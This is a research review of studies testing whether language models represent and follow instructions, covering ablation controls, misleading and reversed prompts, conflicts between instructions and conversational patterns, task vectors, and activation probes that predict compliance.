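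The instruction mattered more when the trials revealed its contents less directly. In one experiment, participants find their way through a subway network. The instruction lists which keys mean north, south, east and west, while the record shows only which key the person pressed and which station came next. A reader can work out what a key means from this, but only after the person has used it. Without the instruction, Centaur's score worsened from 1.16 to 1.46, compared with 1.61 for guessing. Centaur kept only a third of its advantage over guessing, so its predictions had depended at least partly on the instruction.

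But part of that loss may have another cause. Centaur scored better on the subway experiment with the choice history alone (1.30) than with everything except the instruction. Oh and Gobet found similar reversals in the smaller models. In an experiment where participants chose between gambles described in words, these models had an average R of −0.31 without the instruction and 0.16 when the content was masked too. The researchers suggest that, without an instruction, a model may treat the trials as part of the wrong task. A prompt can also lower a model's score just because the training data contained nothing like it.

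Another reason to expect a small effect is that both studies, Liu and Ding's and Oh and Gobet's, removed instructions from experiments that were in the training data. The models had seen many sessions of each experiment, so the wording of a single trial might have been enough to identify it. A model would need the instructions more in an unfamiliar experiment.

A model's accuracy on experiments used in training is a poor guide to its accuracy on new ones. With suitable training settings, a model of only 0.6 billion parameters matched Centaur on new participants in the Psych-101 experiments. On 18 experiments from outside the training data, the larger models did much better than the smaller ones, and only three of the fourteen models beat the best model not trained on Psych-101.

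The scores also average over whole sessions. An instruction should help most at the start, before the model can infer the task from earlier trials. A model that didn't use the instruction at all but recovered after a few trials would therefore have nearly the same average. Scoring the first few choices separately would be a more sensitive test.

### Changing the order of trials

A model could use the content of earlier trials but misuse their order, for instance by giving extra weight to recent choices in an experiment where order is irrelevant. Oh and Gobet therefore shuffled the trials before each predicted choice in two experiments, using 50 random orders per choice, and measured how much the model's probabilities varied.

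In the first experiment, participants saw three objects and picked the odd one out. The objects were drawn at random each time and there was no feedback, so the order of earlier trials should make no difference. Shuffling them hardly changed the trained models' predictions. In the second experiment, participants chose between payments at different times, and each offer depended on their previous answer, so the order contained information. Shuffling these trials changed the predictions.

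The first result is evidence that the models don't simply follow recent choices regardless of the task. Oh and Gobet's suggestion that the models had learned how each experiment works is less clearly supported. A model that ignored all earlier trials would also give stable predictions in the odd-one-out experiment. In the payment experiment, shuffling produces sequences of offers that the procedure could never have generated, so the models may have reacted to the strange input. There was also only one experiment of each kind, because order matters in most of Psych-101.

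### Questions without the passage

Liu and Ding adapted their method from older tests of language understanding, in which researchers gave a model only part of the input. In 2018, Poliak and colleagues did this with natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They gave models only the second sentence. For example, that sentence might be "Nobody is outside", which isn't enough to determine whether the first sentence contradicts it. If a model does better than chance over many pairs, the second sentences must contain cues to the answer. The people who wrote them might, for instance, have used "nobody" mostly for contradictions.

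Researchers have run the same kind of check on reading tests by asking the questions without the passage. Liu and Ding mention a related cue in multiple-choice tests, where the option "All above choices are correct" is often right. Models trained on such tests therefore develop a strong bias towards that option, even when it is wrong.

A high score on partial input is a more serious problem for these tests than for Centaur. Whether one sentence contradicts another depends on both, so a model that sees only one should fail. Centaur's task is to predict what a person will choose, and that person's earlier choices are legitimate evidence. Using them is a shortcut only if someone takes Centaur's accuracy as evidence that it understands the task.

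In both cases, success on partial input shows that a model can do the task without the missing part, but not that it ignores that part when it is present. The same limit applies to any such control, including the version for agents in which the tester withholds the rule.

### An order the participants had not followed

Redundancy cannot explain the results with the order to output J, because that order contradicted the rest of the prompt. Another possible explanation is that Centaur was trained to predict what participants chose. Liu and Ding left the participant's real choices in the prompt below the order, and many of them were not J. Anyone predicting the participant's next choice would conclude that the participant was not following the order. In the task where participants judged a value from several cues, the answers were numbers, so J was not an option.

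Centaur might therefore have represented the order correctly and still predicted, also correctly, that the participant would do something else, or it might have failed to register the order at all. The scores are compatible with both explanations. Comparing the prompts that contained the order with those that had no instruction could at least show whether the order had any effect, but Liu and Ding report no statistical test of that difference. Researchers would have to probe Centaur's activations to learn whether it represented the order, and intervene on them to learn whether the order influenced its predictions. Disobedience would be more informative in a general model trained to carry out requests.

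## Instructions that contradict the examples or the usual task

In 2020, a general language model could hardly follow written instructions. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave GPT-2, a base model with 1.5 billion parameters, the kind of instructions that crowdsourcing workers receive. One task was to write questions about a news story from a list of its highlights. The simplest task was to write the nth word of a sentence. GPT-2 got this right 2% of the time, whereas picking a word at random from a ten-word sentence would succeed 10% of the time.

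Efrat and Levy revised each instruction until they found the wording that worked best, and they ignored any irrelevant text after a valid answer. Even so, GPT-2 followed the instructions in only 4.2% of its attempts at the news task and in less than 1% at two similar tasks. In the news task, 24% of its outputs continued the source text, for example with more highlights, and 49% contained "why" or "how" questions, which the instructions had ruled out. GPT-2's developers had trained it only to continue text, and a list of highlights is likely to continue with more highlights. Its scores are therefore mainly useful as a baseline for measuring progress.

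### Prompts that describe the wrong task

Prompts soon began to improve models' scores on many language tasks, and many researchers assumed that the models were using them as instructions. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, tested this assumption on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence implies another. They wrote more than 30 templates of five types:

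| Type | Text added to the two sentences |
|---|---|
| Instructive | "Can we infer that...?" |
| Moderately misleading | "Can that be paraphrased as...?" |
| Extremely misleading | "is this a sports news?" |
| Irrelevant | A remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long |
| Empty | None |

The researchers trained several models on between 4 and 256 solved examples written in one of these templates. GPT-3 saw the examples in its prompt instead, because OpenAI's quotas severely limited further training of that model. The right answer was always the answer to the inference question, whatever the template asked. A model that used the instruction should have learned faster from the instructive templates than from the irrelevant ones, but the models learned just as fast from both. The results for misleading templates were mixed. For example, a 3-billion-parameter version of T0, an instruction-tuned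 model, learned as fast from the moderately misleading templates as from the good ones, but more slowly from the extremely misleading ones. The models generally did much worse with the empty templates than with all the others.

The solved examples make these results hard to interpret. Under a misleading template, the answers contradicted the instruction, and training rewarded the models for matching the answers. A person who saw 32 answers that didn't fit the question would probably also stop relying on the question. Without solved examples, most models did little better than guessing. T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, was the only model whose accuracy differed significantly between all the types of template. It still did fairly well on the inference task when the template asked for something else.

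Webson and Pavlick had also assumed that people would do badly with irrelevant or misleading instructions. Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* by giving people almost the same prompts. Each person answered one test question, followed by four control questions, so nobody could learn the task from examples. For the misleading instructions, the researchers chose sentences for which the instructed task and the usual inference task had opposite answers. For example, one passage explains that male rabbits are bucks and females are does. People were asked whether the passage has many words in common with the sentence "A female rabbit is called a buck". The correct answer is yes, but someone who treated it as an inference question would answer no.

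People given irrelevant instructions mostly did the inference task anyway. When a complaint about inflections (grammatical word endings) replaced the instruction, they chose the inference answer 79% of the time, and the models chose it 67% to 83% of the time. A model's success with an irrelevant prompt is therefore poor evidence that it reads instructions differently from people.

People usually followed misleading instructions, while T0++ and Flan-T5, both instruction-tuned models, tended to do inference instead, as did GPT-3.5 to a lesser extent. GPT-4 behaved more like people overall but was inconsistent. When one prompt asked whether two sentences had the same meaning, GPT-4 always gave the inference answer and people never did. Inference may be an unusually natural default, and the researchers did not test other tasks as the default.

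### Why a contradiction is informative

The rabbit question is a good test because habit and instruction lead to different answers, as they do for the folder in which Anna's files are the newest. If the instruction had also asked for inference, the model would have been about equally likely to answer correctly whether or not it used the instruction.

A tester can create a contradiction by keeping the input and reversing the instruction. Suppose the input is a film review that reads "Warm, clever and very funny". The standard instruction asks for the sentiment of the review, and the reversed one asks for the opposite sentiment. A model can respond in four ways:

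| Standard instruction | Reversed instruction | Simplest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | The model judges the review correctly and follows both instructions. |
| positive | positive | It judges the review correctly and ignores the reversal. |
| negative | negative | It misjudges the review and ignores the reversal. |
| negative | positive | It misjudges the review and follows the reversal. |

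The model answers "negative" to the reversed instruction in two rows. In one of them, it ignored the instruction and made a mistake that happened to give the correct answer. The tester needs both answers to tell these rows apart.

A complementary test changes the form of the instruction but keeps its meaning, so the answer should stay the same. In *Separating form and meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) had GPT-3.5 judge whether two English sentences were paraphrases, then had it translate parts of the prompt into German and judge again. It gave the same answer in 93% of cases when only the instruction was in German, 85% when only the sentences were, and 84% when both were. The model's interpretation of the task therefore seems to have depended slightly on the language of the instruction, but the language of the sentences affected its answers more. Some of the changes may be random,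 because the researchers allowed a little randomness in the model's answers.

### Arithmetic in base 9

Researchers can also change the rules of a familiar task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) does this with eleven tasks. For example, it asks models to add numbers in bases other than 10, to run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

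Base 9 has no digit above 8, so a column carries at nine instead of ten. To add 36 and 47, one starts with 6 + 7. This makes thirteen, which is one nine and four, so one writes 4 and carries 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 makes 8, and the answer is 84. A model that adds in base 10 would write 83.

The answer 83 could mean that the model had not registered the words "base 9", or that it had registered them and still added in base 10. Wu and colleagues therefore included an easier comprehension question for each task. For arithmetic, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 18, for example, is 20 in base 9 and 19 in base 10. For chess, they asked where the knights and bishops start.

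GPT-4 and three other models of the time did better than guessing on most of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the usual versions. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. The comprehension questions cannot rule out every misunderstanding, since naming the next number requires applying the new rule only once. Most people would also add less accurately in base 9 than in base 10, even if they understood base 9 perfectly. A lower score on the altered task is therefore better evidence of limited transfer than of a misunderstood instruction.

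Many models now handle simpler rule changes fairly well. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) tested models on penalty shoot-outs in which, for example, a team scores by missing the net. Two reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, named the right winner every time, and the other twelve models averaged around 90%. Scores were lower when models were given three solved examples, but this comparison used questions from the half that models had found hardest, so the choice of questions may explain the drop.

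### Asking for the wrong answer

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, applied the reversed-instruction method to five Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. The models had to choose a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, name the opposite of a text's sentiment, or give twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. They also did each task in the normal way on the same inputs. The main measure was a failure rate:

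failure rate = inputs answered correctly under both instructions / inputs answered correctly under the standard instruction

"Correctly" here means the normal answer, which is the wrong response to the non-standard instruction. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and still gives the right answer to 60 of those 80 when told not to, its failure rate is 75%. These are the results for a set of school reading questions and a set of film reviews, in per cent:

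| Parameters | Reading, standard accuracy | Reading, failure rate | Reviews, standard accuracy | Reviews, failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 70 | 96 | 82 | 94 |
| 2 billion | 81 | 98 | 85 | 84 |
| 4 billion | 91 | 81 | 89 | 37 |
| 9 billion | 93 | 25 | 90 | 50 |
| 27 billion | 95 | 4 | 92 | 9 |

The smallest model, which has about half as many parameters as GPT-2, answered 70% of the reading questions correctly. When told to choose a wrong option, it still chose the right one for nearly all of that 70%, a failure that its standard accuracy alone would not have revealed.

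The middle of the table is harder to interpret. Choosing answers at random would give a failure rate of 25% on the four-option reading questions and 50% on the two-option sentiment task. The 9-billion-parameter model matched both figures, so its averages do not show that it was following the instruction. Its failure rate also varied widely with the wording of the instruction. On a set of financial news sentences, it averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so it must have followed at least one wording nearly always and mostly ignored another.

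The arithmetic results have a different problem, which is that any number other than the original answer counts as a success, even if it isn't twice that answer. On one set of 180 problems, the 2-billion-parameter model had a failure rate of only 22%, but it had solved only about eleven of the problems (6%) in the first place. Size did not always help, since the largest model solved 97% of the same set but had a failure rate of 18%, against 5% for the 9-billion-parameter model.

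The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so a model told to double its answer had to solve the problem and double the result before it wrote anything. The models may therefore have failed in some cases because they could not do both steps at once, even if they had registered the instruction.

### Fifty turns of the wrong answer

In these tests, the competing habit came from training, but it can also come from the conversation itself, as when Hu and Lewis planted wrong answers in the record of the n-back task. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, studied this kind of conflict with very simple instructions. In one version, the user asks the model to answer every question in the conversation with "USA". Between 1 and 50 questions follow, each with "EU" filled in by the researchers as the assistant's answer, and then the model freely answers one more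 question from the user. "USA" means that the model followed the instruction, and "EU" means that it followed the pattern.

They tested 13 models on 13 instructions, with 35 sets of questions at each of twelve conversation lengths. Another three instructions, tested on three models, brought the total to 16. Five of the main instructions required a fixed phrase. The other eight required a full response, such as a translation of each question into Russian after earlier turns had used French. These are the average percentages of instruction-following answers for some of the models:

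| Model | Fixed phrase | Full response |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 62 |
| GPT-5.2, without reasoning | 10 | 57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 8 | 38 |
| Hermes 4 70B, without reasoning | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |
| Average of all 13 models | 27 | 43 |

Eight of the twelve conversation lengths had 16 contrary turns or fewer, so the averages mostly describe short conversations. With fixed phrases, four models followed the instruction at most 50% of the time after a single contrary turn, while Llama 3.3 still followed it 95% of the time after 50 such turns. Camassa and Shiller could not explain why the two Llama models did so well. Scores on a test of difficult science questions and on a standard test of instruction following did not significantly predict how well models kept to a fixed phrase. With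 13 models, though, the study could have detected only a strong relationship.

The content of the phrase mattered too. Models said "I love being helpful" as instructed in 32% of cases but "I hate being helpful" in only 18%. Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time on average when the phrase agreed with its training or with the facts, and 6% when it did not. The researchers conclude that models follow an instruction for longer if it agrees with the values they learned in training. But the pattern changed along with the instruction, so when models were told to say they loved being helpful, the earlier answers said they hated it. Claude may have avoided repeating the unpleasant pattern without being any more inclined to follow the pleasant instruction.

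### Longer answers and written reasoning

Models followed instructions more often on average when they had to write a full response. Such responses differ from fixed phrases in two ways, because they depend on the question and they vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller used the three additional instructions to separate these features. One asked the model to classify each question as "science" or "humanities", which requires reading the question but produces a single word. The other two asked for a few sentences about animals or geography, whatever the question was. The percentages are again averages over all conversation lengths:

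| Instruction | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a fixed phrase | 8 | 10 | 99 |
| Classify the question in one word | 20 | 17 | 93 |
| Write about geography | 42 | 79 | 51 |
| Write about animals | 40 | 94 | 73 |

Reading the question made little difference to how well Gemma and GPT-5.2 did, but both did much better when the answers were longer and more varied. The researchers suggest that a repeated word strongly activates the parts of a model that copy earlier text, while varied sentences give those parts less to copy, but they did not test this. Llama, the third model, did far better on single words, however. The varied answers were also longer, so the design doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of length.

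Written reasoning helped both models that Camassa and Shiller tested with it. GPT-5.2 rose from 17% to 64% on fixed phrases (the 17% figure is 10% in the study's main results) and from 57% to 92% on full responses. Hermes 4 rose from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on full responses.

Three examples of Hermes's reasoning show different kinds of failure. In a conversation with 43 contrary turns, it noted that the user had asked for Russian but the earlier answers were in French. After wavering, it decided that the user had probably meant French and answered in French. In the second example, it concluded that the assistant must be programmed to avoid negative statements and so could not say "I hate being helpful". In the third, it identified "EU" as a mistake and reasoned that "the response should be 'USA'", but still answered "EU". The researchers do not report how common each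 kind of failure was.

### Weak priority or a missing representation

A model that answers "EU" may still have understood the instruction, because the conversation is ambiguous. A user who wanted "USA" would probably have complained after a few wrong answers, but this user keeps asking questions. Perhaps the user changed their mind or made a mistake at the start, as in Hermes's interpretation of the Russian example. The order to output J in Centaur's prompts raised a similar difficulty.

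Camassa and Shiller tried to remove the ambiguity by telling six models in advance that the earlier answers would be forced and that the forcing would stop at some point. In the "USA" task, this raised Gemma 3 12B from 14% to 54% and Gemma 3 27B from 8% to 35%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash only from 7% to 11%. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%. They attribute this fall to the small sample of 15 trials per conversation length, but the average covers several lengths, so such a large drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The warning also mentioned the unwanted answer once more, which may have made that answer more likely.

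Ambiguity therefore seems to explain some, but not most, of the failures. It does not explain well why some models switched after one contrary turn, since a single wrong answer looks more like a slip than a change of plan. It also does not explain why GPT-5.2 followed the instruction much more often when it had to write sentences, because the user's wishes were equally unclear in both cases.

A second possibility is that a model represents the instruction but gives it too little weight against the pattern. Hermes's "USA" example fits this account, since the right answer appeared in its reasoning just before it wrote the wrong one. Camassa and Shiller tested OLMo 3.1 32B before and after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. After one contrary turn, the earlier version followed 30% of the full-response instructions and the later one 94%. The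 training could have improved the model's understanding of the instructions, but tasks such as translating into Russian are hard to misunderstand, so it seems more likely that the model gave the instructions more weight.

The models' predictions of their own behaviour are weaker evidence. Before the last question, Camassa and Shiller asked each model whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right in 83.5% of cases, but always predicting the pattern would have been right in about 73%. Llama 3.3 predicted in only 14% of cases that it would follow the instruction, then followed it in 93%. The prediction question also described both options, so a model could answer it without remembering the original instruction. Asking for a prediction also changed some models' behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the fixed-phrase instructions in 41% of cases normally and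 in 14% after making a prediction.

Research on activations has examined a related conflict, between a developer's instructions and a user's request. *Who is In Charge?* reports that the model it studied reliably encoded such conflicts early in processing, even when its output didn't respect the developer's priority. In *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), probes on three models predicted which instruction the model would follow with 93% to 97% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the possible outcomes). The first result is more relevant here, because a probe could make that prediction even if the model no longer represented the other instruction. Neither study is direct evidence about the "USA" and "EU" case, where an instruction conflicts with a pattern of answers.

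Two additions to Camassa and Shiller's experiment would make its failures easier to interpret. The first is a condition with no contrary turns. Even the shortest conversations contained one, so the experiment didn't measure how often Hermes or Qwen3 would output "USA" without opposition. The second is a question asking the models which word the user had requested. A model that correctly answered "USA" to that question and then output "EU" would have retained the instruction without following it, whereas one that gave "EU" both times might have lost the instruction.

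## Where an instruction takes effect inside the model

Researchers can compare activations at different places in the prompt and the answer to find out whether a model has lost an instruction or failed to apply it. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did this with instructions that ask for a judgement, such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" Such an instruction could change how the model represents the sentence, how it turns that representation into an answer, or both. They concluded that it mainly affects how the model produces the answer.

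### Judging an item

The models had to answer "yes" or "no" to one question about a short text, called an item here. Each of the five tasks had 5,000 items. The models judged whether a sentence was grammatical, whether it contained a stereotype, whether its reasoning made sense, whether it fitted common knowledge, and whether the last sentence of a story gave an object's correct location. Most items came in two versions. For example, a text in which Ali is 35 years older than Wei is plausible if it says Ali is Wei's parent and implausible if it says Ali is Wei's child.

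The main experiments used versions of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model received the items in three layouts: the instruction before the item, the item before the instruction, and four solved examples instead of an instruction. At every layer, Waldis and colleagues trained two linear probes to predict the correct judgement, one from the average vector for the item's tokens and the other from the average vector for the answer's tokens.

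Across the three layouts, the accuracy of the item probes varied by at most 0.7 points in either direction, and that of the answer probes by at most 2.2. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and the models' performance, on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.15 for the item probes and 0.62 for the answer probes. The models performed better where the answer's activations contained more information about the correct judgement, but not where the item's activations did.

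To test whether the instruction caused this difference, the researchers blocked attention to it in the layout where the instruction comes first. When they blocked it for all later tokens, the share of correct answers fell by 58 points, while probe accuracy fell by only 0.8 points at the item and 3.0 at the answer. When they blocked it only for the item's tokens, the share of correct answers fell by just 4 points.

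The prompt was the same in both versions, which differed only in whether the tokens after the item had direct access to the instruction. Blocking that access must therefore have caused the additional loss of 54 points.

But the loss reflects the form of the answers as well as understanding. The models had given about 66% correct answers in this layout, so a drop of 58 points leaves about 8%, while guessing "yes" or "no" would give about 50%. Most of the answers must therefore have been in the wrong form, which is unsurprising because the instruction also told the models to write "yes" or "no". Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat the 58 points as an upper bound.

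The small loss in the other version is also hard to interpret, because a model that normally uses both routes might have relied on the direct one when the researchers blocked the route through the item. The average also combines tasks with different results. Blocking the item's access to the instruction lowered performance on grammar by 13 points but improved it on the stories.

### Whether the item's tokens stand for comprehension

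Waldis and colleagues use the item's tokens as a stand-in for processing language and the answer's tokens as a stand-in for producing it. Because they probed for the correct judgement and not for the instruction, the experiment does not show that the models understand equally well in every layout and differ only in how they express that understanding.

A probe for grammar is trained on grammar labels, so it can succeed even if the model has not registered the question. If the vectors for a sentence always contain information about its grammar, the probe will find it with or without an instruction. The stable scores therefore show that the model's analysis of the sentence hardly depends on the instruction, but they do not show whether the model understood the task.

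When the item comes before the instruction, the item's vectors cannot contain anything from the instruction, because these models process text from left to right. The models still gave about 63% correct answers in this layout. Whatever they understood of the instruction must have been in later tokens, possibly those of the instruction itself, which the two sets of probes did not cover.

The high correlation at the answer may arise partly because the probes were detecting the word "yes" or "no" that the model had just written. The answer probes agreed most with the models' behaviour when applied to the early layers, where a token's vector still mainly reflects the token itself.

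Two further tests support a narrower version of the claim. When the instruction asked how many times the letter "a" appeared, the probe's accuracy on the original judgement fell by 10 points at the answer but only 2 at the item. When the researchers reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", answer accuracy fell by up to 20.9 points, but probe accuracy changed little in either place. The models still contained the information they needed but converted it into the requested word less reliably.

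Likewise, instruction-tuned and base models held similar information at the item, but the tuned models held substantially more at the answer. This fits Drożdż and Heilbron's story test, in which tuning improved the models' explicit answers about where objects were but not their implicit ones.

### Moving a task to another prompt

Researchers can search for the task representation more directly by taking a vector from one prompt and putting it into another. If the model then performs the first prompt's task, the vector must contain enough information to set it off. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, developed an early version of this method. Their prompts contained solved examples instead of an instruction, such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", to which the model should reply "Yellow". The procedure has four steps:

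1. Give the model the examples, followed by a dummy query such as "Plum →".
2. Save the vector for the final arrow at one of the middle layers. This is the task vector.
3. Start again with a prompt that contains only the real query, "Corn →".
4. When the model reaches the same layer, replace the arrow's vector with the saved one and let the model finish.

The saved vector comes from a dummy query, so it does not contain the answer for corn. The second prompt omits the examples, so the model cannot look back at them. With the task vector, the models kept about 80% to 90% of their usual accuracy over 18 tasks. Without it, they reached only 10% to 20%.

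Hendel and colleagues also inserted a task vector into a prompt whose examples showed a different task. The examples gave the next letter of the alphabet, while the vector came from a task of capitalizing letters. The model wrote the capital letter in 77% of cases, although it still had access to the examples.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified some of the parts that build such a representation. They examined attention heads, the units within each layer that move information between tokens. They averaged each head's output over many prompts with correct examples of a task. Then they shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the task was no longer clear, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. The heads that raised the probability of the right answer most carried the task, and the sum of their average outputs is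 the function vector.

In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, adding a function vector built from only ten heads raised accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% when the prompts contained no examples. In Llama 2 70B, which needed more heads, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J had to complete "When I think of the word [X], it usually means", it gave the opposite of X in 67.7% of cases with the vector and 0.3% without it.

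However, Todd and colleagues counted only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten examples. The vector triggers an ability the model already has, so it need not contain a full description of the task.

### Only at some tokens, and only for some tasks

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 models example questions and answers, marked "Q:" and "A:", and tried to move vectors from several of the marks. On most tasks, only the vector at the last colon before an answer worked. Vectors from the other marks restored almost none of the accuracy. This suggests that the models did not keep a task representation active while they read. If they had, a vector from almost any token after the first few examples should have worked.

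A probe choosing among 14 tasks nevertheless identified the correct one almost perfectly at all these places. Differences in vocabulary would make some tasks easier to tell apart, but accuracy stayed high for a group of tasks with the same vocabulary. The models therefore carried information about the task throughout, but in most places it was not in a form that could make them perform the task in a new prompt. Tang and colleagues found the same gap between present and usable information with the jar and the boxes.

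Even the vector at the last colon worked well for only 12 of the 14 tasks. It failed for counting the colours or the fruits in a list of three words. With 32 examples in the original prompt, the moved vector recovered less than half of the models' normal accuracy on these two tasks. The models had learned both tasks from the examples, so they must have used something that the vector did not contain.

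When a prompt asked for a series of different operations on different words, the moved vector usually supported only the first operation. Li and colleagues found that representations of later steps formed at the commas just before those steps. An instruction with several parts, such as sorting files by date but putting Anna's at the top, may therefore have no single vector that a researcher could move. The method would also miss a representation spread over several tokens or layers, because it mostly replaces the vector for one token at one layer.

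### Vectors from written instructions

In *Patches of Nonlinearity*, Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) took their vectors from written instructions, whereas the studies so far used examples. They worked with OLMo 2 models at three stages of training, using pairs of instructions that apply to the same query. For instance, the correct answer to "cold" is "colder" if the instruction is to give the comparative and "hot" if it is to give the opposite.

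Researchers saved the vectors for the last punctuation mark of the instruction, then used them to replace those of a filler token before the query. The right answer moved up in the model's ranking of possible next words. Since the punctuation mark comes before the query, the model must have formed a useful representation of the instruction before it processed the word the instruction would apply to.

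Vectors from two layers together often had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects:

effect(layer i and layer j) ≥ effect(layer i) + effect(layer j)

This affects how to interpret earlier studies, because a researcher who tests one layer at a time may find almost no effect and wrongly conclude that that layer plays no part.

Li and colleagues found that working vectors form just before an answer, which seems to conflict with this early representation, but two differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy. A written instruction is complete at its full stop, whereas a series of examples may go on. Li and colleagues also counted only correct answers, while Bigoulaeva and colleagues measured improvements in the right word's rank. A move from 50th place to fifth is a large improvement in rank, but the model still gives a wrong answer.

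Bigoulaeva and colleagues also trained a probe to identify the task from the saved vectors. It was right more than 98% of the time, even though each of the paired instructions came in 200 wordings. The probe was equally accurate on base models, so a model can distinguish instructions before it is specifically trained to follow them. The wordings of an instruction probably shared words that identify the task, such as "colour" or "opposite", so this result is weaker evidence that the vectors encode meaning.

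The study also introduced a score called instructional accuracy, which credits an answer of the requested kind even when it is wrong. For example, if the instruction asks for an animal's typical colour and the model answers "brown" for a polar bear, the answer fails on exact match but gets credit for instructional accuracy because brown is a colour. The researchers defined the acceptable kinds of answer for each task by hand. Most models scored above 50% on instructional accuracy for most tasks.

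A high score does not prove that a model understood the whole instruction. If the task is to write Y or N, a model that always writes Y gets a perfect score. But the score can separate wrong answers from answers outside the allowed options, which exact matching counts together. In the attention-blocking experiment, it could have shown how much of the 58-point loss came from answers that were neither "yes" nor "no".

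### A direction that predicts compliance

If a model represents an instruction before it answers, its activations might also predict whether it will follow that instruction. In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) sorted responses into successes and failures using IFEval, a test in which a program can check whether each instruction was followed. They then searched the model's representation of the prompt for a direction that separated the two groups. Such a direction gives each prompt a single score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in its representation.

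Heo and colleagues found a direction that predicted whether a response would comply. In their terms, the task is what the model has to write, such as a letter, and the instruction is a constraint on it, such as a word limit. The direction still predicted compliance on new tasks, but not with new types of instruction. Such a direction may therefore reflect how the model handles particular constraints rather than a general tendency to follow instructions.

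Heo and colleagues then steered the model by shifting its vectors along the direction as it ran. This increased the rate of compliance more than random shifts did, without making the responses worse. The direction therefore has some influence on behaviour, but steering can work even if the model does not normally use that direction to determine its output.

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) computed a separate vector for each instruction by subtracting the model's activations without the instruction from its activations with it. Adding this vector to the activations can, for example, help the model keep to a required output format. The method does not need a signal common to all instructions.

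### One mechanism or many

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, tested directly whether such a common signal exists. Their nine tasks ranged from writing a sentence with a given number of words to writing a review with a given sentiment. For each task they trained specialist probes to tell responses that met the request from responses that did not. They also trained general probes on all nine tasks together. These are the average accuracies in per cent, where guessing would give 50%:

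| | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist probes, average of nine tasks | 75 | 76 | 71 |
| General probes | 68 | 72 | 63 |

The general probes did worse in all three models, but this alone is weak evidence that the tasks don't share a representation. A single probe covering nine tasks would probably lose some accuracy even if the tasks shared part of their representation.

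The other tests are more informative. Specialist probes usually transferred poorly to other tasks, with some exceptions among related ones. Rocchetti and Ferrara also erased the information that one probe relied on and measured how much another probe suffered:

drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% and guessing would score 50%, the probe loses 20 of its 40 points of advantage over guessing, a drop of one half. Erasing what the general probe used had little effect on most specialist probes. If a common signal of compliance were important to all nine tasks, the erasure should have lowered their accuracy more. The researchers concluded that the models coordinate several skills and have no universal mechanism for following instructions.

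This fits Heo and colleagues' finding that their direction did not carry over to new types of instruction, and Stolfo and colleagues' use of a different vector for each type. But erasing information from a probe's input shows how two probes are related, not what happens to the model's own responses.

Rocchetti and Ferrara also found that their probes did no better than guessing between the end of the prompt and the start of the response. Accuracy then rose sharply as the response went on. They took this to mean that the models monitor their compliance while writing and do not plan it in advance.

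Their method could not have shown planning, however. They collected responses beforehand, from four models and from existing texts, and paired them with prompts, instead of letting each model write its own response and then labeling it. To create a failure, they might pair a good 20-word sentence with a request for five words. The model under test then read the prompt and the response together. Its activations before the response could not contain information about which sentence the researchers had attached, so the probes had to score about 50%.

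The same problem affects the claim about monitoring. The later probes show that a model's activations distinguish suitable from unsuitable responses as the model reads them. That is a form of comprehension, but a model could recognise a 20-word sentence as too long and still write one itself. Heo and colleagues asked instead whether the response a model went on to write would comply.

### Predicting success before the answer

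Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, also read activations before the model wrote anything, but predicted whether it would solve a problem in mathematics or programming. They measured the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, averaged over three sets of mathematics problems:

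| Reasoning effort | Problems solved | Linear probe | Length of question alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.55 |
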